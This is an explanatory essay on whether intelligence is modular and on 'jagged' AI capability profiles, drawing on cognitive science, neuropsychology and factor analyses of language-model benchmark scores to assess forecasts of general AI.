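# Is intelligence modular? How machines can out-learn people in some ways and trail them in others, and what that means for forecasting general AI

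## The argument and the terms it uses

In debates about forecasting AI, to call intelligence modular is to say that it consists of many separable abilities, which machines can acquire at different times. An ability in this sense is any kind of cognitive task on which someone can score performance: recall, planning, learning a new skill. Ways of learning count too. Practice by trial and error, reading, and picking up a rule from two or three examples are distinct processes, and a machine could be better than people at one of them and worse at another. If so, success at one thing may say little about when anyone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive abilities. (Authors set the exact bar for AGI at quite different heights.)

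The argument runs in four steps:

1. Intelligence consists of separable abilities, including separable ways of learning.
2. Machine performance on these abilities does not rise in step.
3. So a machine can be above people in some abilities and below them in others at the same time.
4. So there is no single moment of "human level", and progress in one ability is weak evidence about the date of a general breakthrough, an advance that brings machines to human level across all or nearly all abilities.

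Versions of this argument predate chatbots. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander considered "widely varying sub-abilities" as one explanation for slow progress in chess and driving. By then, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had disagreed for years over whether machines would reach human level piecemeal or suddenly. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, credits the newer phrase "jagged intelligence" to Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. In 2024, Karpathy contrasted AI models' mix of excellent and catastrophic results with human abilities, which improve together from birth to adulthood. Helen Toner, in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, traces the image to a study that Ethan Mollick co-wrote. Jaggedness now means how much a system's scores, relative to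 people's, vary across abilities.

### How machines learn

Most of the systems in this debate are neural networks, programs that pass an input, such as the pixels of a dog photo, through layers of arithmetic until the last layer gives an output, such as the dog's breed. The output depends on the network's parameters, adjustable numbers that set the strength of its connections. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, has about 175 billion parameters, according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Training changes the parameters to improve the outputs.

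A language model is first trained on text. It receives a passage with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then works out which parameters contributed to the error and adjusts them to make the correct word more likely. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", for example, the model should give "deserved" a much higher probability than "grapes". Companies repeat this process over web pages, books and transcripts, then train the model further on people's choices between competing answers.

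Reinforcement learning gives at least one ordinary engineering reason why a model might be better at some tasks than others. The model attempts thousands of mathematics problems, for example, and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, and less well in creative writing or philosophy, as Metz notes. Toner adds business strategy, where it may take years to learn whether a strategy worked.

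All of this training changes the model's parameters, but in-context learning does not. For example, a user can paste the rules of an unfamiliar game into the model's input, and the model can play by those rules for the rest of the conversation. It loses the skill once that text is no longer in the input. Continual learning would mean continuing to learn from new experience and retaining what was learned, without losing older skills. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) describes the lack of continual learning as "amnesia", because the system has to re-learn its context in every interaction.

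Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience. A teenager learns to drive in dozens of hours, while a language model takes in more text than anyone could read in a lifetime before it writes well. "Learns faster" is therefore ambiguous, because a model that trains on a library's worth of text in months learns faster than any student in calendar time but may learn far less per page.

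Researchers measure all this with benchmarks, which are collections of test items meant to evaluate a particular ability. Scores can mislead because test questions can leak into training data. GPT-4, for example, did very well on programming problems published before 2021 and much worse on later ones, according to The Yale Review. Some questions are also invalid. Stanford HAI (2026), in its AI Index, cites a review that found invalid questions at rates from 2% on one mathematics benchmark to 42% on another. A score also describes only the models tested. In March 2026 the researcher François Chollet released ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions and that untrained people can solve. Metz reports that the leading systems at the time mastered none of them, but that result doesn't carry over to later models.

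A narrow system, such as a chess program, does one task or one family of tasks. A general-purpose model is a single trained model, usually built on a language model, that people use for many kinds of task. Hardly anyone disputes the modular argument for narrow systems, since nobody expects a chess program to write letters. It is harder to say whether the argument holds for a general-purpose model, which uses one set of parameters for all its tasks.

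### A profile of five abilities

Take an invented system and score it on five abilities, with 100 standing for the median adult.

| Ability | Score (median adult = 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Recalling facts | 300 |
| Solving written mathematics problems | 140 |
| Planning a task of many steps | 70 |
| Learning a new game from a few tries | 40 |
| Keeping a skill learned last week | 10 |

A list like this is a capability profile. The system is ahead of people in recall and mathematics, and behind them in planning and in both rows about learning. One commentator could call it ahead of people and another could call it behind, each supported by good data, while agreeing on every score.

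The five scores support only a row-by-row comparison with 100, because their average depends on whether high scores can offset low ones. The mean is 112, which suggests a system slightly better than a person, but it drops to 64 if every score is capped at 100 on the grounds that surplus recall can't make up for forgetting.

Others have used toy profiles before. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* imagines social, spatial and scientific intelligence, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and assigns every combination a level of effort needed to build it and a level of power it would confer. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the profiles of several real AI systems across eight capabilities. Language, social cognition and semantic memory (stored general knowledge) were among the strongest, and action planning, instrumental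 reasoning and object permanence (knowing that a hidden thing still exists) were among the weakest. The systems differed in overall level, but their capabilities ranked in largely the same order.

### What each premise needs

Evidence from psychology and neuroscience bears on premise 1, that abilities are separable. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the dominant model of human test scores, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, as a hierarchy. A general factor sits at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and memory come below it, and dozens of narrow abilities form the base. The general factor is a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. Because the model includes both a general factor and distinct abilities, citing either one doesn't settle whether abilities are separable. The premise requires only that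 they can be separated in machines, even if not in people.

Whether learning itself is modular is more contested. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* sets out two hypotheses. On the evolved-modularity view, general learning exists, if at all, only inside specific modules, which are parts of a mind that each do one kind of work largely independently of the others. On the "universal learner" view, most learning comes from one algorithm, an idea with roots in Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a simple, uniform architecture. Some people claim much more than the premise requires. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, argued that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future holds only "better and better gadgets".

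The scores of successive models bear on premise 2, that performance doesn't rise in step, and not all of them support the modular view. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) treated AI models like people taking a battery of intelligence tests, using 39 models and 14 benchmarks in all. He compared eight of the benchmarks in pairs, and all 28 correlations were positive, so a model that did well on one tended to do well on the others. A single component explained 90% of the variance on a core set of five benchmarks, but that share had fallen to 77% by 2024, which Krakauer interprets as a sign of growing specialisation. His results are preliminary, and they concern how models rank against each other, not how they compare with people. If each model's scores were the five-row profile above multiplied by a different factor, the correlations would be perfect but the profile would be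 just as jagged.

The third premise, that a machine can be better than people at some tasks and worse at others, has the best support of the four. Narrow systems alone would establish it. Stockfish, a free chess program, would easily beat the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, as Newman (2025) observes in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, but it can only play chess. General-purpose models are more interesting cases. A Google model scored at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet Stanford HAI reports that AI models still can't reliably tell the time. In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick identifies memory as a weakness that improved very little while reading, mathematics and reasoning improved rapidly. Many of the failures that people pointed out in 2024 have disappeared, but the premise holds as long as other gaps remain.

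Premise 4 contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that there is no single moment when AI reaches human level. Current disagreement is broadly consistent with this. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the systems of the day "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). Four scholars at the University of California, San Diego, whose case Erika Johnson describes, argue that current language models already are AGI by reasonable standards. The disagreement is partly over definitions, but the systems' uneven abilities make it possible.

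The other claim is that progress in one ability is weak evidence of a general breakthrough. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defends a version of this claim for both failures and successes. It argues that odd errors don't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that an excellent IQ score doesn't justify assumptions about anything outside that kind of test. We can infer a person's related skills from one skill because human skills are correlated, but The Yale Review denies that this inference carries over to AI.

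Even if one strong ability is weak evidence about a machine's other abilities today, it could be better evidence about when general AI will arrive, because one ability might help to produce the rest. The argument therefore needs a further premise beyond the first three. Toner describes people who expect that once AI can automate AI research, it will do the research that repairs its remaining weaknesses. She thinks unevenness may well persist, and wants forecasters to ask in what order capabilities will arrive and how far apart. The evidence relevant to this further premise includes evidence on timing, on whether the last gaps close together, and on whether a few strong abilities can generate the others.

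### The rival picture: one capacity that lifts everything

The opposing view is that intelligence is one general capacity, and that building it brings improvement everywhere. Alexander (2023), in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, defends this view without appealing to any mystical essence. He treats concepts as bundles of useful correlations. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at lifting, boxing and wrestling, and "strength" remains a good word even if Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger would each win some of those contests. Alexander argues that mental abilities are correlated about as strongly as physical ones, citing a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, and 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands.

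He also offers a cause, which is the part of his argument that matters for forecasting. He describes the brain as a "blob" of neural network that learns whatever it needs to. A bigger, more cleverly arranged blob with more training data will probably do better on a very wide variety of tasks. OpenAI bet on that idea while other groups hand-coded expert knowledge of language into their programs, and OpenAI's approach won. Alexander doesn't claim that such a system would beat people in every way, and he points out that people aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way either.

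Human history is the other main support. People fly faster than the falcon and dive deeper than the sperm whale with no instinct for either. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book on AI risk, attributes this to the versatility of minds selected for solving problems in a broad sense. In December 2025, Hassabis made a related case against Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who rejects the idea of general intelligence. The Decoder reported that Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but held that brains and AI models could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) replied that time, memory and attention are never sufficient, so people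 handle only a sliver of possible problems and don't notice the rest. The paper also distinguishes AI that can do tasks from AI that can learn to do them. This narrows the dispute somewhat, because Hassabis's generality concerns what a system could learn. A perfectly general learner could still have the lopsided profile in the table if it had practised some things more than others.

The strictest version, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, treats general intelligence as binary. A system either has it or lacks it, and one that has it works in a qualitatively different way from everything before. This contradicts the claim that there is no single moment when AI reaches human level. But it is consistent with the other half of premise 4, because if earlier systems lack general intelligence altogether, their scores are poor evidence about when it will arrive.

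Alexander's milder version has nearly the opposite pattern, as the invented system shows. If each new release doubles all five scores, planning passes 100 in the first release, learning a game in the second, and keeping a skill only in the fourth, when recall stands at 4,800. So even when growth is perfectly even, the system doesn't reach human level in every ability at once. The mixed profile of premise 3 therefore doesn't depend on premise 2, since unequal starting points are enough to produce it. But a forecaster who knew the profile and saw recall double could count the doublings left before the last ability passed 100. If the next release instead doubled only recall and mathematics, the mean would rise from 112 to 200, but the score for keeping a skill would be no closer to 100.

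## What it means for a mind, or its learning, to be modular

Premise 1 is that intelligence consists of separable abilities. Since the philosopher Jerry Fodor published *The Modularity of Mind* in 1983, people have disagreed about how separate the parts of a mind must be to count as modules, and his account is still the strictest.

Fodor's central idea was informational encapsulation. An encapsulated system uses only its input and its own store of information, not whatever else the person knows. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. A viewer who measures the lines will believe they are equal but still see them as unequal, because the new belief doesn't reach the part of the visual system that estimates length.

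The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains the eight other features on Fodor's list:

- Domain specificity: the system deals with a narrow range of questions, such as whose face this is.
- Mandatory operation: it runs whether or not the person wants it to. English speakers can't hear English as mere noise.
- Speed: it takes half a second or less.
- Shallow outputs: vision might deliver "dog" or "chair", but not "proton".
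- Limited central access: people are aware of what a sentence means, but not of the steps by which they worked it out.
- Fixed neural architecture: it has its own circuitry in the brain.
- Characteristic breakdowns: an injury can destroy the ability to recognise faces and leave the rest of vision intact.
- A characteristic timetable: children produce single words at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24.

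A system is a module in Fodor's sense if it has most of these features to an appreciable degree, and encapsulation matters most. He thought perception and language qualified, but critics dispute even that. In one experiment, people listened to a sentence containing "*eel", with the first sound missing. They heard "wheel" when the sentence ended with "axle" and "peel" when it ended with "orange", so context apparently affected their perception. Defenders reply that many such effects arise in judgement or attention, after perception has finished. For example, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged the target to be farther away, but the effect disappeared in a follow-up study in which people reported only how far away it looked.

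### Fodor's argument that reasoning is not modular

Fodor thought that input systems, such as vision, worked like this, but he argued that central systems, which decide what to believe and what to do, can't be modules.

Suppose you want to know whether your neighbours are away. Their closed curtains are relevant, but so are today's rail strike and a remark they made last month about a cousin's wedding. In principle, anything you know could bear on the answer. Fodor called this property isotropy, and his example was that "our botany constrains our astronomy". The credibility of a belief also depends on how simply it fits with everything else you believe, a property he called "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Modules are encapsulated, which means they can't draw on everything you know, so whatever judges beliefs in this way isn't a module.

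The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this argument as difficult to resist. The easiest reply is to deny that modules have to be encapsulated, but that reply is about a different kind of module.

This matters for forecasting because planning, solving new problems and deciding what to believe are much of what people mean by AGI. On Fodor's account, all three belong to the part of the mind that isn't divided into modules. Fodor's kind of module therefore supports premise 1 well for seeing and parsing sentences, but not for reasoning.

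### Massive modularity and functional specialisation

Other theorists extended modularity to the whole mind, including reasoning and planning. This view is called massive modularity, and its main defenders are the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the philosopher Peter Carruthers.

Our ancestors repeatedly had to find food, shelter and mates. Cosmides and Tooby argued that if specialised systems solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones, natural selection should have produced a mind full of them. The philosopher Richard Samuels questioned whether specialised systems have this advantage, since a few general problem-solvers with access to a library of specialised programs might do just as well.

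Carruthers added an argument from design. He said a complex organism can evolve only if selection can change its parts separately, so a complex mind must consist of such parts. But constraints on how brains grow seem to prevent evolution from resizing one area without resizing others. He also argued from computation that a mind would never decide anything if it checked everything it knew before each decision, so its parts must have limited access to information. That doesn't quite follow either, since a part could have access to everything the mind knows but check only some of it for each decision.

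To make massive modularity plausible, its defenders also had to relax the definition of a module. Carruthers, in his essay *Moderately Massive Modularity*, allowed modules to take beliefs as inputs and produce beliefs or desires as outputs, but still held that they could be fast, mandatory and innately channelled. In his 2006 book he dropped speed, innateness and encapsulation, and later in the book, domain specificity. By the end, he required only that damage could impair a module separately and that the rest of the mind couldn't observe its internal workings. Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban, in *Modularity in cognition* (2006), defined modules by functional specialisation alone, so a part that does a particular job can be a module without being automatic or encapsulated.

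The forecasting argument requires only separability of performance, which is a weaker condition than any of these. Performance is separable if a system can be much better at one ability than at another, and can improve at one without a matching improvement in the other. A woman who grew up speaking French and never studied German meets this condition, but we wouldn't say she has a French module, because she could have learned German with the same memory and the same methods. Samuels's general problem-solver would also meet the condition if some programs were missing from its library.

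This weak reading makes premise 1 easy to defend but gives less support to the conclusion about timing. If abilities were encapsulated modules, improving one would do little for the others, and engineers would have to build those separately. If abilities are separable only in the way that French and German are, a better general learner would pick up all of them faster. So a forecaster who expects the last gaps to close slowly needs stronger support than uneven scores. One possibility is that there are different kinds of learning, and a machine could have one kind but lack another.

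### Patients who can learn in one way and not another

The best-known evidence comes from H.M., a patient who had brain surgery for severe epilepsy in 1953. The surgeons removed most of the hippocampus on both sides and much of the surrounding cortex, according to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader. The operation made his seizures less frequent but left him with severe, lasting amnesia. He could hold six digits in mind and repeat them, but he couldn't commit new events to long-term memory.

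The psychologist Brenda Milner asked H.M. to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand and the page only in a mirror, which everybody finds awkward at first. His errors fell over three days of practice, and he kept the improvement from one day to the next. He was learning the skill normally, or close to it, yet he had no memory of having done the task before.

H.M.'s case alone doesn't show that there are two kinds of learning. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this sort of case to a damaged knee. A person with a bad knee may be able to walk but not run, because running demands more of the same knee. Likewise, remembering an event might demand more of a single learning system than learning to trace a star does.

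For this reason, neuropsychologists look for a second patient with the opposite problem. Hans-Lukas Teuber named the combined pattern a double dissociation in 1955. Two invented patients, Ann and Ben, can illustrate it.

1. After a brain injury, Ann reads normally but can't do arithmetic. Either her injury damaged something that arithmetic requires and reading doesn't, or arithmetic is just harder.
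2. Ben has a different injury. He does arithmetic normally but can't read. If arithmetic were just the harder use of one system, an injury bad enough to stop him reading should have stopped him doing arithmetic too.
3. The simplest explanation is that each skill depends on something that the other doesn't, and that Ann and Ben have lost different things.

H.M. has a real counterpart in a patient known as K.F., who had suffered a severe head injury. K.F. could recall only the first of two digits, but he learned new pairs of words at a normal rate. In the 1960s most psychologists believed that information could reach long-term memory only through short-term memory. When the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard about K.F., he called the case theoretically impossible, as Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation*. Psychologists then moved towards models with a second route into long-term memory.

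The reasoning can still go wrong. Suppose reading and arithmetic use the same system, and that as damage to it increases, arithmetic declines steadily while reading holds up at first and then collapses. Ann has mild damage and scores 95% in reading and 70% in arithmetic. Ben has severe damage and scores 10% and 30%. Ann is better at reading than arithmetic and Ben is better at arithmetic than reading, which looks like a double dissociation, but Ben has lost more of the same system and is worse than Ann at both. Shallice therefore recommended comparing the patients with each other on each task, so that a double dissociation requires Ann to beat Ben at reading and Ben to beat Ann at arithmetic.

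Even a result that passes this check has other possible explanations. Two people with blind spots in different parts of the visual field pass it, since each sees what the other misses, but nobody thinks each patch of the visual field has its own module. Davies concludes that double dissociation supports separate modules by inference to the best explanation, as evidence does elsewhere in science, but doesn't prove that they exist.

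Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, applied this logic to learning. Their participants had to predict the weather from cards. On each trial, a computer showed one, two or three of four cards, the participant pressed a key for sun or rain, and the computer showed whether the guess was right. Each card went with sun at a fixed rate of about 75%, 57%, 43% or 25%. The same combination could mean sun on one trial and rain on the next, so remembering particular trials was not much help, and participants had to build up a sense of the odds.

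Amnesic patients can do this. In *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, Knowlton, Squire and Gluck found that they improved from 50% correct, the rate expected from guessing, to about 65%, at the same rate as healthy people. The 1996 study also tested patients without dementia who had Parkinson's disease, which disrupts the neostriatum, a structure deep in the brain. These patients failed to learn to predict the weather but remembered the training session normally. The amnesic patients learned the task but had severe difficulty remembering the session. Each group therefore did better than the other at one of the two tasks, as Shallice's check requires. The study concluded that the two groups had damage to "separate and parallel learning systems", one for facts and events and the other for habits that build up gradually.

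Further work established what separates the two systems. Shohamy (2004) pointed out that most of the tasks Parkinson's patients had failed gave feedback after every trial and most of the tasks they had succeeded at didn't, but that the tasks also differed in many other ways. Her team therefore gave patients the same weather problem with and without feedback. The patients had trouble learning by guess and correction, but not when they only had to observe the cards and the weather together. This is close to premise 1's claim about ways of learning, because the material stayed the same and only the way of learning it changed.

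Healthy people seem to have both systems and to switch between them. Foerde, Knowlton and Poldrack scanned people's brains while they learned a card task, sometimes while also counting high-pitched tones. According to a summary on the website Memory Key, the hippocampus was involved when people could concentrate, and the striatum was active when they were distracted. Distraction didn't appear to hurt their performance at the time, so no one could have told from the training scores alone that they had learned in two different ways. But later they knew less about the task they had learned while distracted, and they couldn't extrapolate from it.

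### Animals that learn some things and not others

Animal studies suggest there may be more than two kinds of learning. Until the 1960s, many psychologists assumed an animal could learn to connect any signal with any consequence that closely followed it. John Garcia and Robert Koelling tested this in 1966 by giving rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a clicking noise whenever they licked it. They gave some of the rats electric shocks and made others ill with X-rays or a lithium salt. Afterwards, the shocked rats avoided water that came with light and noise but not water with the flavour, and the sick rats did the reverse. All the rats had experienced the flavour, light and noise together, but which of these they learned to avoid depended on whether they were shocked or made ill. Rats can also learn to avoid a taste when the illness comes an hour or more later, a delay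 far too long for most other learning of this type.

Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds in autumn and finds many of them months later. In the laboratory, nutcrackers remembered locations better than three species of jay did, but they did not outperform all three at remembering colours. If nutcrackers had better memory in general, they should have outperformed all three on both.

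The psychologist C. R. Gallistel went furthest in *The Organization of Learning* (1990), arguing that looking for a general learning process makes as little sense as looking for a general sense organ. Eyes and ears have different structures because light and sound pose different problems, and he thought the same was true of the mechanisms for learning where home is and learning what is poisonous.

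His favourite cases include the desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then runs straight back to its nest. To do this it has to keep a running total of the distance and direction of every leg. An ant that goes 30 metres north and then 40 metres east is 50 metres from home, since 30² + 40² = 50², and it must head roughly southwest. If an experimenter moves the ant before it sets off for home, it still runs the same distance in the same direction, and arrives where the nest would have been if it hadn't been moved. The ant finds its way by adding vectors, and can't have learned the route by reward because it has never taken it before.

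The ant is better evidence for Gallistel's view than the rats are. A single associative process could produce the rats' result if it started with a strong bias towards linking tastes with sickness, but the ant adds vectors, which is a different computation from association. A critic could still object that the ant is only tracking its position, not learning in the way a student learns algebra. These cases also don't establish massive modularity, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a mechanism can be specific to one domain and still not be a module on Carruthers's definition.

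### Damaged networks that look modular

The most serious challenge to the reasoning behind double dissociation came from artificial neural networks. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) studied a network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. He wanted to explain why, after brain damage, some people read concrete words such as "cat" better than abstract words such as "fact", while others show the reverse. One patient read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, and another read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. Plaut found both patterns, which seem to require two modules, when he damaged his network, even though by his description it had no separable components.

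Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a simpler network, with one layer of units for spelling and one for meaning. They trained ten versions on 80 words, copied each version ten times, and treated the 100 copies as simulated patients. They removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, most networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. So random damage to one set of connections could produce either deficit.

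There is some reason to discount this result. Malharin and colleagues counted a double dissociation if just one simulated patient in each direction showed a difference between the two kinds of word, however small. With 100 patients, chance variation could produce a few exceptions. Juola and Plunkett's *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes this its main point. The apparent dissociations in their network were the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers write up the most striking patients they meet, they may be selecting cases from the tails of a similar curve.

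Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, defends part of the older logic. He argues that damage to a network without modules can impair one kind of item more than another, but can't also produce the opposite pattern, as long as the network is large enough that single units don't act as modules. For example, practice on "dint" improves a network's pronunciation of "tint", because the same changes to the connections help with both, while practice on "pint" makes it worse. Regular words therefore support each other, so the network learns them sooner and they survive more damage. Frequent practice can protect very common irregular words just as well. Bullinaria thinks his disagreement with Plaut is more about terminology than results.

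The weather experiment is less vulnerable to the bell-curve problem than the cases of H.M. and K.F. because its patients were selected for a diagnosis of amnesia or Parkinson's disease, not for an unusual pair of scores. But a group average can hide differences between patients, which is why many neuropsychologists prefer single cases. *Commentary on Thomas* points out that learning after an injury also changes the undamaged parts of the brain. This is a problem for both methods, because the standard reasoning assumes those parts stay as they were.

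Malharin and colleagues also found some evidence for modules. When they damaged the connections within the meaning layer, nearly all the networks did worse on concrete words. Those connections had apparently specialised during training in keeping concrete words distinct, although nobody had assigned them that role. The paper describes this as partial modularity.

### Modules that develop, and brain areas with several jobs

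In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith had similarly argued that modules in children are largely a product of development. Infants begin with slight biases, such as a tendency to look at faces, and parts of the brain specialise as they process more of the same material.

Her best evidence concerns Williams syndrome, a genetic condition. Adults who have it tend to know far more words than adults with Down's syndrome but to be worse with numbers. When Karmiloff-Smith and her colleagues tested very young children with the two conditions, those with Williams syndrome had no advantage in vocabulary and did better on a test of number. Because the adult pattern was absent in early childhood, it can't simply reflect an intact inborn language module and a damaged inborn number module.

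Brain scans pose a different problem for the idea that the mind is modular. Michael Anderson, who studies what he calls neural reuse, argues that most sizeable regions of the cortex take part in many tasks. Researchers once thought that one area was dedicated to faces and another, Broca's area, to speech. But the face area also responds to cars and birds, and Broca's area also helps people recognise and sequence actions. On this view, two abilities differ mainly in which combination of regions they use. Damage to a shared region could harm both abilities, and improving one ability could help or hinder the other.

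Karmiloff-Smith and Anderson both undermine Fodor's claim that modules have fixed circuitry, and Karmiloff-Smith also undermines his claim that they are innate. Neither undermines premise 1 in the form that the forecasting argument needs, because adults with Williams syndrome have uneven abilities however those abilities developed. Plaut showed that a single network with no separate components can, after damage, be good at one kind of word and bad at another. This is a problem for anyone who infers modules from uneven performance, but it supports the premise by showing that uneven performance doesn't require modules.

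The claim about ways of learning is less well supported. The patients give good reason to think that people have at least two, and Gallistel's ants suggest that some animals have others. Beyond that, the number depends on how finely one divides them. The human division also follows the anatomy of the hippocampus and the striatum, which machines don't share, so we would need to test machines to find out whether their learning divides in the same places.

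Injuries show that people can lose mental abilities one at a time, but those abilities may still improve together. Healthy people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Similarly, a car's brakes and headlights fail separately, yet an expensive car usually has better versions of both than a cheap one.

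## Whether abilities rise together

The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated, and later researchers have found the same pattern in many populations. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between two mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Premise 2 is that machines' abilities don't rise together. If machines' scores show the same positive correlation as people's, or a stronger one, the premise looks doubtful.

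Spearman explained the correlations by a general factor. To find one, researchers look for the weighted total of test scores that captures the most variation between people. Suppose there are 12 tests and every pair correlates at *r*. The best total, called the first principal component, then captures (1 + 11*r*)/12 of the variation, which is 8% when *r* is 0, 54% when *r* is 0.5 and 100% when *r* is 1. Factor analysis, a closely related method, leaves out variation specific to a single test and would give 50% instead of 54%. "Variance explained" therefore largely restates how strongly the tests correlate, so a high figure isn't extra evidence about why they do.

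### Correlations without a single cause

Spearman thought something like mental energy caused the correlations between abilities. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical factor, which even many critics accept in some form, from the claim that a single capacity causes it. At least two theories explain the correlations without such a capacity.

Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed the first, mutualism, in 2006. On this theory, abilities help each other grow during childhood. A girl with a large vocabulary follows more explanations, which improves her reasoning, and better reasoning lets her work out more words from context. In a simple example, each ability grows until it reaches its own limit plus half the level of the other ability. If both limits are 30, vocabulary and reasoning both settle at 60, since 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 60. If the limit on vocabulary is raised to 60 and the limit on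 reasoning stays at 30, vocabulary settles at 100 and reasoning at 80. If the two limits vary independently across people, and by equal amounts, the finished abilities correlate at 0.8, so a factor analysis would show a strong general factor even though these people have no general capacity.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published process overlap theory in 2016. They observe that answering any test question takes several mental processes. Only a few tests require people to rotate an image, but almost all require them to keep their attention on a goal. Someone with poor attention will therefore lose marks in both arithmetic and mental rotation, however good she is with numbers and images. In their theory, scores on different tests correlate because the tests share bottlenecks such as attention, and the general factor only summarises those scores.

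These explanations differ over what happens when one ability improves. If a single capacity underlies every ability, raising it lifts every score. In van der Maas's model, vocabulary lessons would eventually help reasoning too. On Kovacs and Conway's theory, practice at mental rotation would do little for arithmetic, but better attention would help with both. Forecasters of AI want to know which explanation is true of machines, but they can't determine that from a table of correlations.

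### General factors in AI models

Like Krakauer, other researchers have applied these methods to AI models' benchmark scores. The analyses so far have found nothing like the extreme modular hypothesis, which *AI Cartography* (2026) states formally. Under that hypothesis, skill in mathematics is entirely independent of skill in, say, following instructions, so benchmark scores wouldn't correlate at all.

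In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) concluded that the abilities of language models were "not monolithic" and identified three factors: comprehension, reasoning, and skill at predicting text. These factors still correlated with each other, at between 0.22 and 0.51, and with only 29 models the statistical fit was poor. Ilić and Gignac used 591 models from a public repository, after discarding thousands of near-copies, and found an average correlation of 0.73, far above the human figure. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied 77 models that had been trained only to predict text, without later training to follow instructions.

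Newer studies cover harder benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found a weaker first component than most studies did. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) both used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same set of tests on every model.

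| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors explain 82% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor explains 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | The first component explains nearly 80%, the first three about 97% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | The first component explains about half |
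| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor explains 75% |
| Zhu | 96, counting different settings of a model separately | 12 | The first factor holds 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the methods differ in which variance they count. But most exceed the 40% to 60% usual for people.

Machines might look more unified than people partly because of how they are tested. Many benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of questions, and models don't get tired, so their scores contain little of the noise that weakens correlations in people. In Ilić and Gignac's set, the average correlation was 0.73 across all the tests but 0.63 among the six shortest. Another possible reason is that none of their tests was spatial.

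Release dates matter more. If you tested children aged 5 to 15 on reading and the high jump, the scores would correlate strongly, because older children are better at both. The same thing happens when a collection of AI models spans several years. Epoch AI notes that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and that models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

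Several researchers have tried to remove this effect. When Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though his sample is so small that the true drop could be anything from zero to about 33 points. When Krakauer made a similar adjustment to his five core benchmarks, the first component still explained 77% of the variance, and all ten correlations stayed positive. Zhu reports that Kearns (2026) adjusted for scale instead, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, and that the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. So a general factor remains after these adjustments, but it is closer in size to the human one.

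Scores in reading, mathematics and programming have all climbed over the same years, and forecasters can treat that shared trend as evidence that these abilities rise together. The adjusted correlations also show that a model unusually good for its date at one of these abilities is usually good for its date at the others.

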